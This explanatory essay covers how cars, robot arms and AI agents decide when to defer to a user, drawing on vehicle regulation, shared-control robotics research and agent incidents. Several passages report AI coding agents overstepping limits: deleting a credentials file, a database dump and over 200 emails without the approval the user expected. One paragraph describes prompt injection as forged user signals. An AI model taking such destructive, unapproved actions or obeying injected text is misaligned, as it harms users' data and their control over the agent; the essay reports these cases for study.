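# Explicit Signals and Inferred Intent: How an AI System Should Decide When to Defer to Its User

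## What it means for a machine to defer, and on what evidence

Many machines now share a task with the people who use them. A car helps hold its lane while the driver steers. A robot arm carries a cup across a kitchen while its owner sits nearby. An AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account) edits files on its user's computer. In each case, the machine's plan can conflict with the person's wishes, and the designer has to decide in advance which prevails. This is difficult mostly because the machine has no direct access to what the person wants. Its only evidence is button presses, words, forces and movements, and some of these are much better guides than others.

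### Three cases

A driver on a motorway crosses a lane line without indicating. The driver may have dozed off, or may be pulling out around a lorry. The car's lane-keeping system can steer it back into the lane, or defer by letting the car go where the driver steers it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), an emergency lane-keeping system should correct the path only when the driver is leaving the lane unintentionally.

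*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the running example of a robot arm that carries a coffee mug down from a cabinet to a table. The person beside it thinks the mug is too high and pushes the arm down. The arm can treat the push as a disturbance and resist. It can give way during the push and then return to its old path, which was the usual practice in robotics when the paper was written. Or it can treat the push as a correction and carry the mug lower for the rest of the trip. Giving way defers to the person only while they are pushing. Changing the plan defers more fully, but the robot may learn something the person didn't intend, because people push clumsily and someone who wants the mug lower may also tilt it. Losey and colleagues therefore restrict the robot's learning to the one aspect of the task that the person was most likely trying to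 correct.

In the last case, a user tells a coding agent to clean up a folder. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a folder of five files: two pieces of trash, two project files, and an old backup holding the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Deferring here means deleting only what the user wants deleted. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents in the illustration destroyed the credentials because they misjudged how much the command covered.

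### Deference, explicit signals and inferred intent

A system defers when it lets the user's wishes, rather than its own plan or default, determine what happens next. An explicit signal is an act whose agreed purpose is to tell the system something, such as using an indicator, pressing a button, giving a confirmation or typing a command. Inferred intent is the system's estimate of what the user wants, based on behaviour or context that the user did not produce to inform the system.

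Researchers draw the line between explicit and implicit in different places. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (Campos and Adorno, 2024) compares definitions from work on human-robot interaction. Some researchers call communication explicit when it is deliberate, while others also require it to be unambiguous. Facial expressions are hard to classify under either definition, because people may exaggerate them when they know someone is watching. *Explicating “Implicit Interaction”* (Serim and Jacucci, 2019) defines an interaction as implicit when the right response does not depend on the user having acted in order to get it. For example, if the lights come on when someone walks into a room, the interaction is implicit if they came to fetch a book, but not if they walked in to make the lights come on.

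The same movement can therefore be either a cue or a signal, and it can change from one to the other as people learn. Alan Dix, in *beyond intention*, gives the example of a car's courtesy light. At first it comes on incidentally when the driver opens the door. Then the driver comes to expect it and waits to read the map until after getting in. Eventually the driver may open and close the door just to get some light, so that opening the door has become a signal even though the car works as it did before. Similarly, a driver who discovers that a firm tug on the wheel quiets the lane-keeping system can start to use the tug as a signal.

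An explicit signal can also leave a good deal to inference. "Clean up this folder" is a plain command to start, but it does not name any files. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, sorts such gaps by the user's state of mind. The user may not care how the system fills in a detail, may have an answer in mind but not have stated it, or may not have formed an answer yet. A user who has forgotten that the folder contains a credentials file has not formed an answer about that file, so there is no intention for the agent to detect. "What the user means" therefore has to include what the user would accept or reject if shown the choice.

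### A scale of signals

Explicit signals and passive behaviour are the two ends of a scale, and a modern car has examples all along it. Many appear in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that help to steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises.

A dedicated command is the strongest evidence of what the driver wants. A button that switches the system on has no other use, and under the regulation the system may come on only through a deliberate action of the driver. A conventional signal such as the indicator is slightly weaker evidence. Its meaning is agreed, but it is meant primarily for other road users, and the car's use of it is secondary. Forceful use of the ordinary controls is weaker still. A driver who pulls hard on the wheel is steering the car and may not mean to signal anything to it, yet the pull is hard to explain except as an attempt to override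 the system. The regulation caps the force a driver needs to override the steering at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

Passive behaviour, such as gaze, ranks lowest. The car must monitor where the driver is looking and, above 10 km/h, issue a warning once the driver has looked away for five seconds. The system treats looking at the road only as a condition for acting, not as a command, and may not begin a manoeuvre while the driver appears disengaged.

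Acts lower on the scale have more possible explanations. People have few reasons to press a button marked "off" besides wanting the machine off, but they have many reasons to glance at a mirror. Similar scales apply to robots and AI agents, running from pressing an emergency-stop button or typing "stop", through shoving the robot hard or undoing the agent's edits by hand, down to going quiet.

### Stopping, starting and approving

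Signals also differ in purpose. An override makes the system stop or yield, a command makes it start something, and a confirmation explicitly approves an action the system has proposed.

The original text of the UN regulation keeps the three apart. A steering input by the driver overrides the system's steering. For a driver-initiated manoeuvre, such as a lane change, the driver must command it explicitly, without a prior request from the system. For a driver-confirmed manoeuvre the system shows a proposal and waits, and if no answer comes it does nothing. Even a yes does not oblige the car to go. It must still hold back if something obstructs the target lane, for instance, or if the reason for the manoeuvre has gone. The steering override comes with no comparable list of conditions. Under these rules, then, the driver's power to make the system yield is close to absolute, and the power to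 set it going is conditional. (An amendment that GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists as adopted makes room for manoeuvres that the system initiates itself.)

When the user gives no signal, a machine that acts unless overridden carries on, while one that needs a command or a confirmation stays as it was.

### Two errors and a threshold

A system can err either through mistaken deference, where it yields or proceeds when the user did not mean it to, or through missed deference, where it resists or carries on when the user meant it to yield.

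Both errors have happened with AI agents. In *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes asking whether any changes were no longer needed and could be deleted. The agent mistakenly deferred by treating the question as permission, and deleted a 16-megabyte database dump. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, experienced the opposite error. According to TMTPost (2026), Yue had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it deleted more than 200 emails anyway, and Yue had to rush back to the computer to kill the process.

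Reducing one error tends to increase the other, so a designer needs a rule for trading them off. Let p be the probability, given everything the system has observed, that the user means it to yield or proceed. Let F be the cost of mistaken deference and M the cost of missed deference, each measured against the cost of having chosen correctly. A system that defers is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. A system that does not defer is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of pM. Deferring is the cheaper choice when

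(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is one half and the system should go with whichever reading is more likely. The rule assumes the system has only two options, so the calculation changes if it can also ask the user.

In a hypothetical lane-keeping system, letting a drowsy driver leave the road is much worse than tugging at the wheel of a driver who meant to change lanes, so we can set F = 80 and M = 20. The system should then defer only if the probability that the lane change is deliberate is above 80/(80 + 20) = 0.8. If it estimates that probability at 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3 × 80 = 24 for deferring and 0.7 × 20 = 14 for resisting. It should resist, even though the driver probably does mean to cross the line. At 0.9, the expected loss is 8 for deferring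 and 18 for resisting, so it should defer.

Suppose an agent halfway through a long job picks up something that might be "stop", but the user may have been talking to a colleague. A needless pause would do little harm, while carrying on against a real order could do a great deal, so let F = 1 and M = 99. The threshold is then 1/100, or 0.01. If the chance that the user meant the agent to stop is only 0.05, the expected loss is 0.95 from stopping and 4.95 from carrying on. The agent should stop, even though there is a 95% chance that the pause is unnecessary.

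The same agent needs a very different threshold for a different job. When the question is whether "clean up" covers the only copy of a credentials file, wrongly proceeding is the worse error, so the threshold moves towards 1. The formula also cannot determine how bad each error is. Somebody has to judge, for example, how many unwanted tugs at the steering wheel are as bad as one car in a ditch.

### Signals as evidence

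The system should treat an explicit signal as evidence for estimating p, not as a substitute for the estimate. Such a signal usually changes p more than anything else the system observes. Under Bayes' rule, the system multiplies the prior odds that the user means it by the ratio of how often the signal appears when users mean it to how often it appears when they do not.

Indicators make a good example because researchers have counted them. Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes*, examined 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers on highways around Gothenburg. The indicator was on before the lane change began in 59.9% of cases, came on only afterwards in 32.9%, and never came on in 7.2%. (Eleven professional drivers made nearly 40% of the changes, so these are rough figures for ordinary motorists.)

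Suppose that a driver who drifts by accident never has the indicator on. The indicator is then off at the start of about 40% of deliberate lane changes and all accidental ones, a ratio of 0.4. If the car's speed and a slow lorry ahead had already put p at 0.9, an indicator that is off lowers the odds from 9:1 to 3.6:1, which makes p about 0.78. That is just under the hypothetical lane-keeping system's threshold, but the driver still probably means to change lanes. A lit indicator is much stronger evidence. If drifting drivers instead have it on one time in a hundred, the ratio is about 60, and p rises from 0.5 to 0.98.

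A missing turn signal is least informative in emergencies, when judging the driver's intent correctly matters most. In a study of 135 lane-change crashes and near-crashes for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, 85% of drivers signalled their planned moves to the left and only 24% signalled their unplanned ones. Jokhio and colleagues describe the unplanned moves as attempts to avoid a crash ahead. A driver swerving around an obstacle has no time to signal, and a car should be more reluctant to resist that driver than any other.

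Even an explicit signal can mislead. It may be a mistake, such as a slip of the finger or a turn indicator left on after the last turn. It may also be a habit, as when someone who has clicked "allow" forty times in a morning clicks it again without reading. A signal can also become outdated. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication (2018)* models a robot's explicit message to a person as evidence that is very strong at first but weakens over time, because intentions change.

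A signal can also be forged. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or file so that an agent will treat it as an instruction from its user. Qu and colleagues distinguish this from the overreach in their cleanup case, which involves no attacker. Forgery is the worst case for the arithmetic above, because the attacker supplies the signal precisely when the user does not mean it.

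Designers can choose among three policies. The first is to require an explicit signal and have the system keep to its plan or default until the user gives one. The second is to have the system infer intent from everything the user does and act on that estimate, whether or not the user has given a formal signal. The third is to vary the requirement with the stakes, so that a faint hint is enough to stop the system but an irreversible action needs explicit approval.

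## The case for requiring an explicit signal

The simplest policy is to make the machine wait for an explicit signal from the user and treat nothing else as an instruction. Vehicle regulators and machine-safety engineers have based many of their rules on this policy, and road-safety campaigners are now trying to stop regulators from relaxing them.

Requiring an explicit signal is attractive mainly because the system doesn't have to infer intent from a model of how people behave when they want something. Such a model is likely to be worst for people who behave unusually, such as a learner or a driver with a stiff neck who rarely turns to look at the mirrors. A button works the same way for all of them. A mechanic can also find a broken button by pressing it, whereas a wrong guess about what somebody wanted may leave no trace. In the introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE (the UN Economic Commission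 for Europe, where governments negotiate common vehicle rules) concedes that the technology for monitoring drivers is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". A camera that cannot detect whether drivers are thinking about the road is a poor means of finding out whether they want to overtake.

A fixed signal also makes the machine predictable. A driver who knows that the car changes lanes only after a flick of the indicator stalk can look around or shift in the seat without wondering whether the movement will trigger a lane change. Instructors can teach a signal in a sentence. UNECE's introduction envisages a common standard for controls, messages and ways of overriding, so that drivers can move safely from one maker's system to another's. Such a standard would seem hard to write for systems that infer intent from learned patterns, because their inferences may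 change with the next software update.

Finally, an explicit signal creates a record of who decided. If a car logs that the driver pressed the turn-signal stalk at 14:03:07, an investigator can establish that the driver asked for the lane change. If the car instead acted on an estimate of what the driver wanted, the log can show only what the software computed.

### The argument from responsibility

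The record matters because Regulation 171 leaves the driver responsible even for manoeuvres that the system starts. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety campaign group in Brussels, considers this unfair as well as dangerous. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), its automation specialist Frank Mütze objects that the car may take over more of the driving while the human stays "100% legally responsible for every action the vehicle takes". If the system needed an explicit signal, drivers would answer only for manoeuvres they had chosen.

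People can be responsible for things they did not choose. We may blame a driving instructor with a second brake pedal for failing to stop a learner's mistake, but only if the instructor had time to see it coming and press the pedal. If responsibility rests on supervision rather than choice, it depends heavily on how much warning the supervisor gets and whether they are paying attention.

Under the regulation, who starts a manoeuvre affects what the manufacturer has to build, but not who is responsible for the result. The manufacturer must design the system to follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres that the system starts. When the driver starts the manoeuvre, the system only assists and need not ensure that it complies with those rules.

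### What the driver has to do under Regulation 171

The original text requires signals at several stages. The system must be off whenever the driver starts the engine, whatever mode the driver chose on the last trip, so the driver has to switch it on each time. Even when on, it may steer only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, it can monitor the driver, and it has detected no relevant failure and no sign that it is outside the conditions it was designed for. If the driver switches it off, no other system may automatically take over the continuous steering or speed control. If emergency braking stops the car, the system may not resume controlling the speed without some input from the driver.

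The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Under paragraph 5.3.7.2, a manoeuvre can begin if the driver commands it, the driver acknowledges a proposal from the system, or the system gives the driver "sufficient notice to react". In all three cases, the system may not start the manoeuvre if it has detected that the driver is disengaged, or while it is warning the driver to pay attention.

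The rules for a proposal are the most detailed. The system must have a justifiable reason for proposing the manoeuvre, show the proposal visually and leave the driver enough time to answer. It may not propose crossing a line that cars are not allowed to cross. The driver must agree before the car carries out the manoeuvre, and even then the car must not proceed if, for instance, it could not resume stable control in the new lane. The rules therefore require a signal without obliging the car to act on a bad one, which answers the common complaint that explicit signals make a machine obey mistakes.

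The regulation also limits how much one approval can cover. Several movements may count as a single manoeuvre if they follow closely and serve one tactical goal, such as changing lanes to get through a junction. Widely separated manoeuvres along a navigation route do not count as one, so a driver who approves a lane change before an exit has not approved every later lane change on the route. The coding agent told to clean up a folder had no such limit on what the command covered.

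The original text does not require a signal for everything. When the system determines that the speed limit has fallen below the car's set speed, it must lower the set speed automatically. Manufacturers may, but need not, have the driver confirm or reject changes of speed. Slowing to a legal speed seldom does harm, while pulling out into another lane is riskier.

### Enabling switches and manual resets

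Factories relied on explicit signals long before cars could steer themselves. An industrial robot arm can kill a person standing in the wrong place, and the robot may be unable to detect why the person is there. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), addresses this partly through two devices that physically prevent the robot from moving without a person's permission.

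One example is the enabling switch, which a technician holds while working close to a robot, for instance to teach it a new path. The usual kind has three positions. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder. Designers allowed for both because a frightened person may do either. A separate command is needed to start the robot moving. Because the technician has to keep giving permission for as long as the robot moves, the switch avoids the outdated signal that a single press can leave behind.

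The other device is the manual reset. Suppose someone walks through a light beam at the edge of the robot's work area and the robot makes a protective stop. When the beam clears a moment later, the robot can't safely infer that the person has left, because they may equally have walked further in and be kneeling behind the machine. Where someone could be inside unseen, the robot stays still until a person presses a reset button, which should be outside the danger area and in a place with a good view of it. The reset only makes the robot ready to start again, and a separate command starts it.

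This is perhaps the strongest example in favour of the policy. The sensor's reading is correct and the inference from it is plausible, yet a robot that acted on it could crush someone. Waiting for the reset delays production by only a few seconds. But the example is unusually favourable, because a factory can train its workers and a stationary robot is generally safe, while a car on a motorway can't safely stop and wait for a signal.

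### From confirmation to notice

The rules for cars have loosened in stages. The original Regulation 171 mentioned manoeuvres that the system initiates, but the paragraph meant to set requirements for them contained only the word "Reserved". Countries later adopted a supplement that deleted such mentions to avoid misreadings. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, records the vote as 41 to 0 and says the responsible task force had not yet proposed approving these manoeuvres.

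According to GlobalAutoRegs, a separate revision, the 01 series of amendments, had meanwhile introduced provisions for system-initiated manoeuvres and for skipping "hands-on requests", the warnings that tell drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. The 02 series goes further. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as covering system-initiated manoeuvres off highways, and also while the car is not asking for hands on the wheel. ETSC gives overtaking as an example, and summarises the result as hands-off driving on motorways and hands-on driving on all other roads, including city streets.

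A UN working party adopted the 02 series as a draft in January 2026. The committee of countries that decides on such amendments adopted it in June, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, before it can take effect. The UN Secretary-General received another regulation from the same session, on fully automated driving, on 28 July 2026. That regulation will be blocked if more than a fifth of the countries object within six months of the notification (United Nations, 2026). If the 02 series follows a similar timetable, it should enter into force around the end of January 2027.

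The change from confirmation to notice means that a manoeuvre goes ahead, rather than being refused, when the driver does nothing. The dashboard shows a message either way, and the original text suggested at least three seconds' notice "where possible". But a driver who does nothing may agree with the manoeuvre, may not have seen the message, or may still be deciding.

Suppose that a car proposes 100 lane changes, that the driver would welcome 90 of them and refuse ten, and that the driver overlooks one message in five. If the car changes lanes only when the driver says yes, it misses 18 welcome lane changes (a fifth of 90) and makes no unwanted ones. If it changes lanes unless the driver says no, it makes all 90 welcome lane changes but also two unwanted ones (a fifth of ten). Leaving aside the effort of saying yes, it is better to require a yes if an unwanted lane change is more than nine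 times as bad as a missed welcome one.

If a car misses a lane change on a motorway, the driver usually spends a few more seconds behind a lorry, or at worst has to take a detour. An unwanted lane change could kill someone if the driver had noticed a motorcyclist whom the sensors missed. Most unwanted lane changes would be harmless, however, because the car has to check for collisions before it moves. Improving those checks weakens the case for requiring confirmation.

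### The dispute over the 02 series

Norway stated reservations when the working party adopted the draft. According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, its representative welcomed the improved monitoring of drivers but thought that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. An automated system must handle every situation reasonably expected where it is meant to operate, while an assistance system may rely on the driver to deal with what it cannot. In effect, Norway worried that the car would behave like an automated system while the rules treated it as an assistance system.

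China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and whether anyone had carried out evaluations or surveys before amending them again. Norway raised a similar question. The task force's chair replied that each new series of amendments added uses and was not meant to repair safety defects in the one before. That explains why the amendments came so quickly, but it is not evidence that the earlier versions were safe. In January 2025, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom had already asked for experience from systems in use, according to a list of documents on GlobalAutoRegs.

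The published reasons in favour are mostly about what the technology makes possible and where manufacturers can sell it. *Smart, safe, symbiotic*, BMW Group's announcement of its first approval under Regulation 171, values the regulation because the company can now offer its hands-off motorway system across Europe without applying for exemptions. It adds that the driver remains involved and that the system's behaviour is controllable and reproducible. The European Union decided to vote for the package containing the 01 series partly because the proposals suited its policy for the car industry.

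Authorities that favour more capable systems also make a safety argument, based on the driver's supervision. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, gave provisional approval in 2026 to Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which combines hands-off driving with manoeuvres that the car starts itself. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW reports testing the system for more than 18 months and judges it at least as safe as other driver assistance because the system monitors the driver continuously and strictly. A spokesperson for Finland's transport agency, Traficom, called the driver's active monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management". On this view, the driver does not need to approve each manoeuvre because an attentive driver can stop any that is wrong.

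ETSC disputes that assumption, arguing that people become less attentive as a system becomes more capable, and that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. In its letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC points out that US crash investigators found in March 2026 that overreliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes. It also cites research by US insurers that found no convincing evidence that such systems prevent crashes beyond those that mandatory equipment, such as automatic emergency braking, already prevents.

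This evidence counts against relying on supervision, but it does less to support confirmation. The crashes happened in the United States, with systems that differ from the European ones, and they do not show that a confirmation step would have helped. A driver who trusts the car too much to watch the road might also confirm without looking. Settling the matter would require comparing crash rates between cars that ask for confirmation and otherwise similar cars that only give notice, and neither side has produced such a comparison.

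ETSC's letter reports that the United Kingdom and Japan wanted to pause the work on driver assistance until better data was available. The task force has since paused its work until it receives concrete proposals. A decision on Tesla's system may create pressure to loosen the rules further. EU countries may vote on the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). If they authorise it, the Commission will have to propose corresponding amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC thinks the system already goes beyond what the 02 series allows.

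### Is a glance at the mirror a signal?

BMW still requires confirmation but has made it almost effortless. On a motorway, its new iX3 can propose a lane change, for instance before an exit, and the driver approves by glancing at the wing mirror. According to BMWBlog, an enthusiast site that tried the car with a BMW engineer, the driver can also start a lane change by using the indicator stalk or by nudging the wheel a few millimetres while checking the mirror. A chime, which drivers can turn off, then confirms the manoeuvre. The original regulation's general requirements for driver-confirmed manoeuvres do not prescribe the form of the confirmation, so a glance can qualify.

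Accepting a lane change by glancing in the mirror is a borderline case. The glance has an agreed meaning, which the driver can learn from the manual, and it counts as a yes only when the car has just proposed a lane change, so it is far more specific than an ordinary look around. But a careful driver also looks in the mirror to decide whether changing lanes is a good idea, so the car may start to move over before the driver has decided.

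Suppose that drivers want 80% of the lane changes their car proposes, and that they look at the mirror 95% of the time when they want the change and 30% of the time when they don't, perhaps to see why the car suggested it. A glance would then raise the probability that the driver wants the change from 80% to about 93%, so about one in 14 lane changes made after a glance would be unwanted. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones. A press of the stalk would be much stronger evidence, because drivers who do not want to change lanes have almost no reason to touch it.

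Unlike the stalk, the glance requires the driver to look towards the lane the car is about to enter. It may therefore be the better safety check, even though it is weaker evidence of what the driver wants. BMW could get both the safety check and clearer evidence of intent by requiring a glance and a press together, and its nudge combined with a mirror check comes close to this. The glance alone is an explicit signal only if the driver knows the convention and can check the mirror without triggering a lane change; otherwise, the car is inferring intent.

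BMW's city system is a little further along the scale. It can drive off by itself when a traffic light turns green if the driver is watching the road. If the driver is looking at a phone, the car gives an alert, waits for the driver to look up and then goes. Most people who look up at an alert do so to find out what is happening, and few would call it a command.

### When people leave the signal out

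The main objection to requiring signals is that they take effort and people often omit them. In the Gothenburg study, drivers signalled before starting to change lanes in only about 60% of cases. A machine that assumes people don't want something unless they signal it will often be wrong, especially when they are busy, tired or in a hurry.

Defenders of explicit signals have a good reply when the signal itself triggers the action. The Gothenburg drivers could change lanes without indicating, so the figures reflect courtesy and habit as much as willingness to signal. If the car will not change lanes until the driver presses the stalk, a driver who wants to change lanes will soon press it. A driver who forgets will notice that nothing has happened and try again. The result is only a short delay if the default is safe, as staying in lane usually is.

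The reply fails when the driver needs the system to yield, as when swerving around an obstacle with no time to indicate. Regulation 171 requires no formal signal in that case, and the driver can override the system by turning the wheel. So even the regulators who rely most on explicit signals require them only for the system to start something, not for it to yield to the driver.

Explicit signals still take effort. A driver might confirm a dozen lane changes on a long journey without much annoyance, but someone supervising an AI agent may face hundreds of requests a day, and people who answer that many tend to stop reading them. Designers can make answering easier, as BMW has done, but a signal is informative partly because it takes effort. People rarely go to the trouble of pressing a button for something they do not want, and they will approve more requests by accident if approving is easier.

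## The case for inferring intent from behaviour

Signals are much harder for some people to give than for others. Someone with little use of their hands may control a wheelchair-mounted robot arm by moving a joystick with their chin or one finger. The joystick usually controls only two or three movements at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes to lift, turn and close the gripper. Having to confirm every step as well would add to the work the robot is meant to reduce.

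In shared control, a person's input and a machine's input combine to move one device. Researchers in this field want the machine to infer the user's goal from what the user is already doing. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) argue that a robot that simply executes the user's input is limited by the inadequacies of the interface. If the user's hand shakes, a robot arm that follows the input exactly will shake too, which is not what the user wants. The joystick command is only evidence of where the arm should go, and the robot may be able to interpret it better by also looking at what is on the table.

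People also cannot list every permission in advance. Someone who sends a robot to fetch the milk presumably also wants it to open the fridge and move the juice out of the way, but would not think to say so. A robot that did only what it had explicit permission to do would not open the fridge, so it could not fetch the milk.

### Scoring goals and blending commands

In Dragan and Srinivasa's method, the robot first lists the objects the person could be reaching for and estimates how likely each one is. It then combines the person's command with its own. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, give a scoring rule that amounts to:

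probability of a goal ∝ prior probability × e^(−excess cost)

The excess cost measures how far the person has gone out of their way if that object is the goal. The robot adds the cost of the movement so far to the lowest cost of reaching the object from the current position, then subtracts the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. If the person has headed straight for the object, the excess is zero. The exponential reflects an assumption that people mostly take efficient routes and that large detours are much rarer than small ones. The robot then divides each score by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

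Dragan and Srinivasa got good results using the sum of squared speeds along the path as the cost. Distance is easier to work out by hand, so the following example uses it instead and counts every 10 cm as one unit of cost.

A robot's gripper is at the edge of a table. A red cup stands 40 cm forward and 30 cm to the left, and a blue cup stands 40 cm forward and 30 cm to the right, so each is 50 cm away. The person steers the gripper 20 cm straight towards the blue cup, so the excess for that cup is zero. The red cup is now 48.4 cm away, so reaching it by this route would take 68.4 cm, an excess of 18.4 cm, or 1.84 units of 10 cm. If the cups were equally likely at the start, the scores are 1 for blue and e^(−1.84) = 0.16 for red, and the probability of blue is 1/1.16 = 0.86. If the prior instead reflects that this person takes the red cup seven times out of ten, the probability of blue is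 0.73.

The arm then carries out the command (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the person's command, P is the robot's command for reaching the most likely goal, and α is the robot's share of control. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on how good the prediction is, but leave open how much help the robot should give at each level of confidence. How much help users prefer varies with the difficulty of the task and with whether the robot has guessed correctly. With two goals, a simple rule is α = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the more likely goal. The robot then contributes nothing when the goals are equally likely and takes over completely when p is 1. When p is 0.86, its share is about 0.7, so small errors in the person's aim matter little. Blending lets the robot defer in part, while the threshold rule makes it either defer or resist.

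*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) notes that blending a safe input from the person with a safe input from the robot can produce an unsafe path. If the person steers to the left of a post and the robot steers to the right, the average goes into the post. The robot therefore has to check the blended path as well as its own.

### A goal that is not on the list

Suppose the person wants a phone 60 cm to the right of the gripper's starting point, rather than either cup. The robot's list of possible goals does not include the phone. The person steers the gripper straight towards it, and for now the robot only observes.

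| Movement so far | Excess for red cup | Excess for blue cup | Probability of blue cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm towards the blue cup | 18.4 cm | 0 cm | 86% |
| 20 cm towards the phone | 34.0 cm | 11.2 cm | 91% |
| 40 cm towards the phone | 70.6 cm | 31.2 cm | 98% |

The robot gives the blue cup a higher probability when the person is heading for the phone than it did when they were heading straight for the blue cup. It compares only the two cups, and although neither fits the movement well, the red one fits much worse. If the phone had been one of the options, the robot would have given it a probability of 74% after the first 20 cm.

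If the robot starts helping at that point, the simple rule gives it a share of 0.81. Suppose the person commands the arm to move right at 10 cm per second, and the robot commands it to move towards the blue cup at the same speed. The arm then moves forward at 7.9 cm per second and to the right at only 3.8, so the person has to fight it. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the robot's share at 0.8 so that the person always keeps some control, but this would hardly help here because 0.8 is so close to 0.81.

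Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, demonstrated the problem on a simulated arm. As the arm moved towards an unlisted goal, the probability of one of the listed goals quickly rose to nearly 100%. Their solution is to measure how well each goal fits the movement in its own right, using a confidence score β:

β = (time steps × dimensions of movement) / (2 × excess cost)

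The person's share of control is 1/β for the most likely goal, or 100% if β is below 1. The figures here leave out a constant that the researchers add to the excess cost. If the robot in the phone example takes a reading every 10 cm and the arm moves in two dimensions, the person's share is 56% after 20 cm and 78% after 40 cm. Under the simple rule, it would have been 19% and then 4%.

In a study with 11 users, this method beat ordinary blending on tasks the robot did not know, and did about as well as giving no help. It therefore removes the harm that blending does on unfamiliar tasks, but the robot can't assist with a new task until the user has demonstrated it. Zurek and colleagues concede that a very erratic operator with a familiar goal may look to the robot like someone with a new goal. The robot might therefore withdraw help from a person with a severe tremor, who may need it most.

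More recent systems don't need a fixed list of goals. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to infer what a person might plausibly do with the objects in view. If someone is moving a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot, the model can identify the pot as the more likely goal even when the laptop is nearer. Casper can still carry out only the skills in its library, such as pouring and pressing buttons.

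In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe, in free-form language, the aim of a person controlling a robot. The model takes a few images of the robot and outputs the current action, such as picking up an apple, and the aim, such as putting the apple on a plate. Its descriptions of the aim scored 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.55 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The score was 0.72 when neither the action nor the aim had appeared in training. In five real tasks in which a robot took over partway through, people spent 40% less time steering with this model's predictions than with Luna's.

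Much of this success may come from the scene, though, rather than from how the person moves. At the very start of an action, when the model has only images from one moment and a list of completed steps, it scores 0.78 for the aim. The score rises only to 0.85 by the time the action is almost complete. An apple beside an empty plate suggests an obvious next step, but a model of what people normally do is less useful to someone who wants to do something unusual with the apple.

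### Reading a push as a correction

A robot can also infer how someone wants a task done. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argues that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. The push is therefore evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. This is why the robot arm carries a mug lower after someone pushes the arm down.

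Their robot judges a possible path by its features, such as its speed and its height above the table, and gives each feature a weight. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wants. It then updates the weights:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

Suppose the planned path averages 40 cm above the table and the person's push lowers that average to 30 cm. If height starts with a weight of zero and the learning rate is 0.05, the new weight is 0.05 × (30 − 40) = −0.5. Height now counts against a path, so the robot plans a lower one for the rest of the trip. If the person then pushes the path down by another 3 cm, the weight falls by only 0.15 more.

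Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people compare this robot with one that gave way when pushed and then went back to its original path. People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time, and it performed the tasks better. They also thought it understood them much better, although they found it no easier to predict. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers showed participants the path to aim for, and the robot had only two features to consider. A robot with no feature for tilt could not learn to keep a cup upright, and might wrongly change its speed or height instead.

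The timing of a push can also help reveal the goal. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested this on data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shaped blocks into coloured holes. If the arm was heading straight for the red hole when someone grabbed it, they probably wanted a different hole. Knowing when someone grabbed the arm, as well as where they grabbed it and which way they first moved it, gave a better estimate of the goal. The advantage disappeared once the data included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, when people often grabbed the arm close to the goal anyway.

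Pushes are less reliable as evidence that the robot has made an error. In earlier work, Wang and colleagues found that people intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. A robot that treats every push as a correction could therefore learn to change behaviour that was not wrong.

### When people adapt to the machine

These methods work best if people move in the way the model expects, but the robot's help changes how they move. Dragan and Srinivasa warn that users react against a robot that pulls hard towards the wrong goal. If the robot then learns from those movements, it learns partly how people resist a robot rather than how they reach for things.

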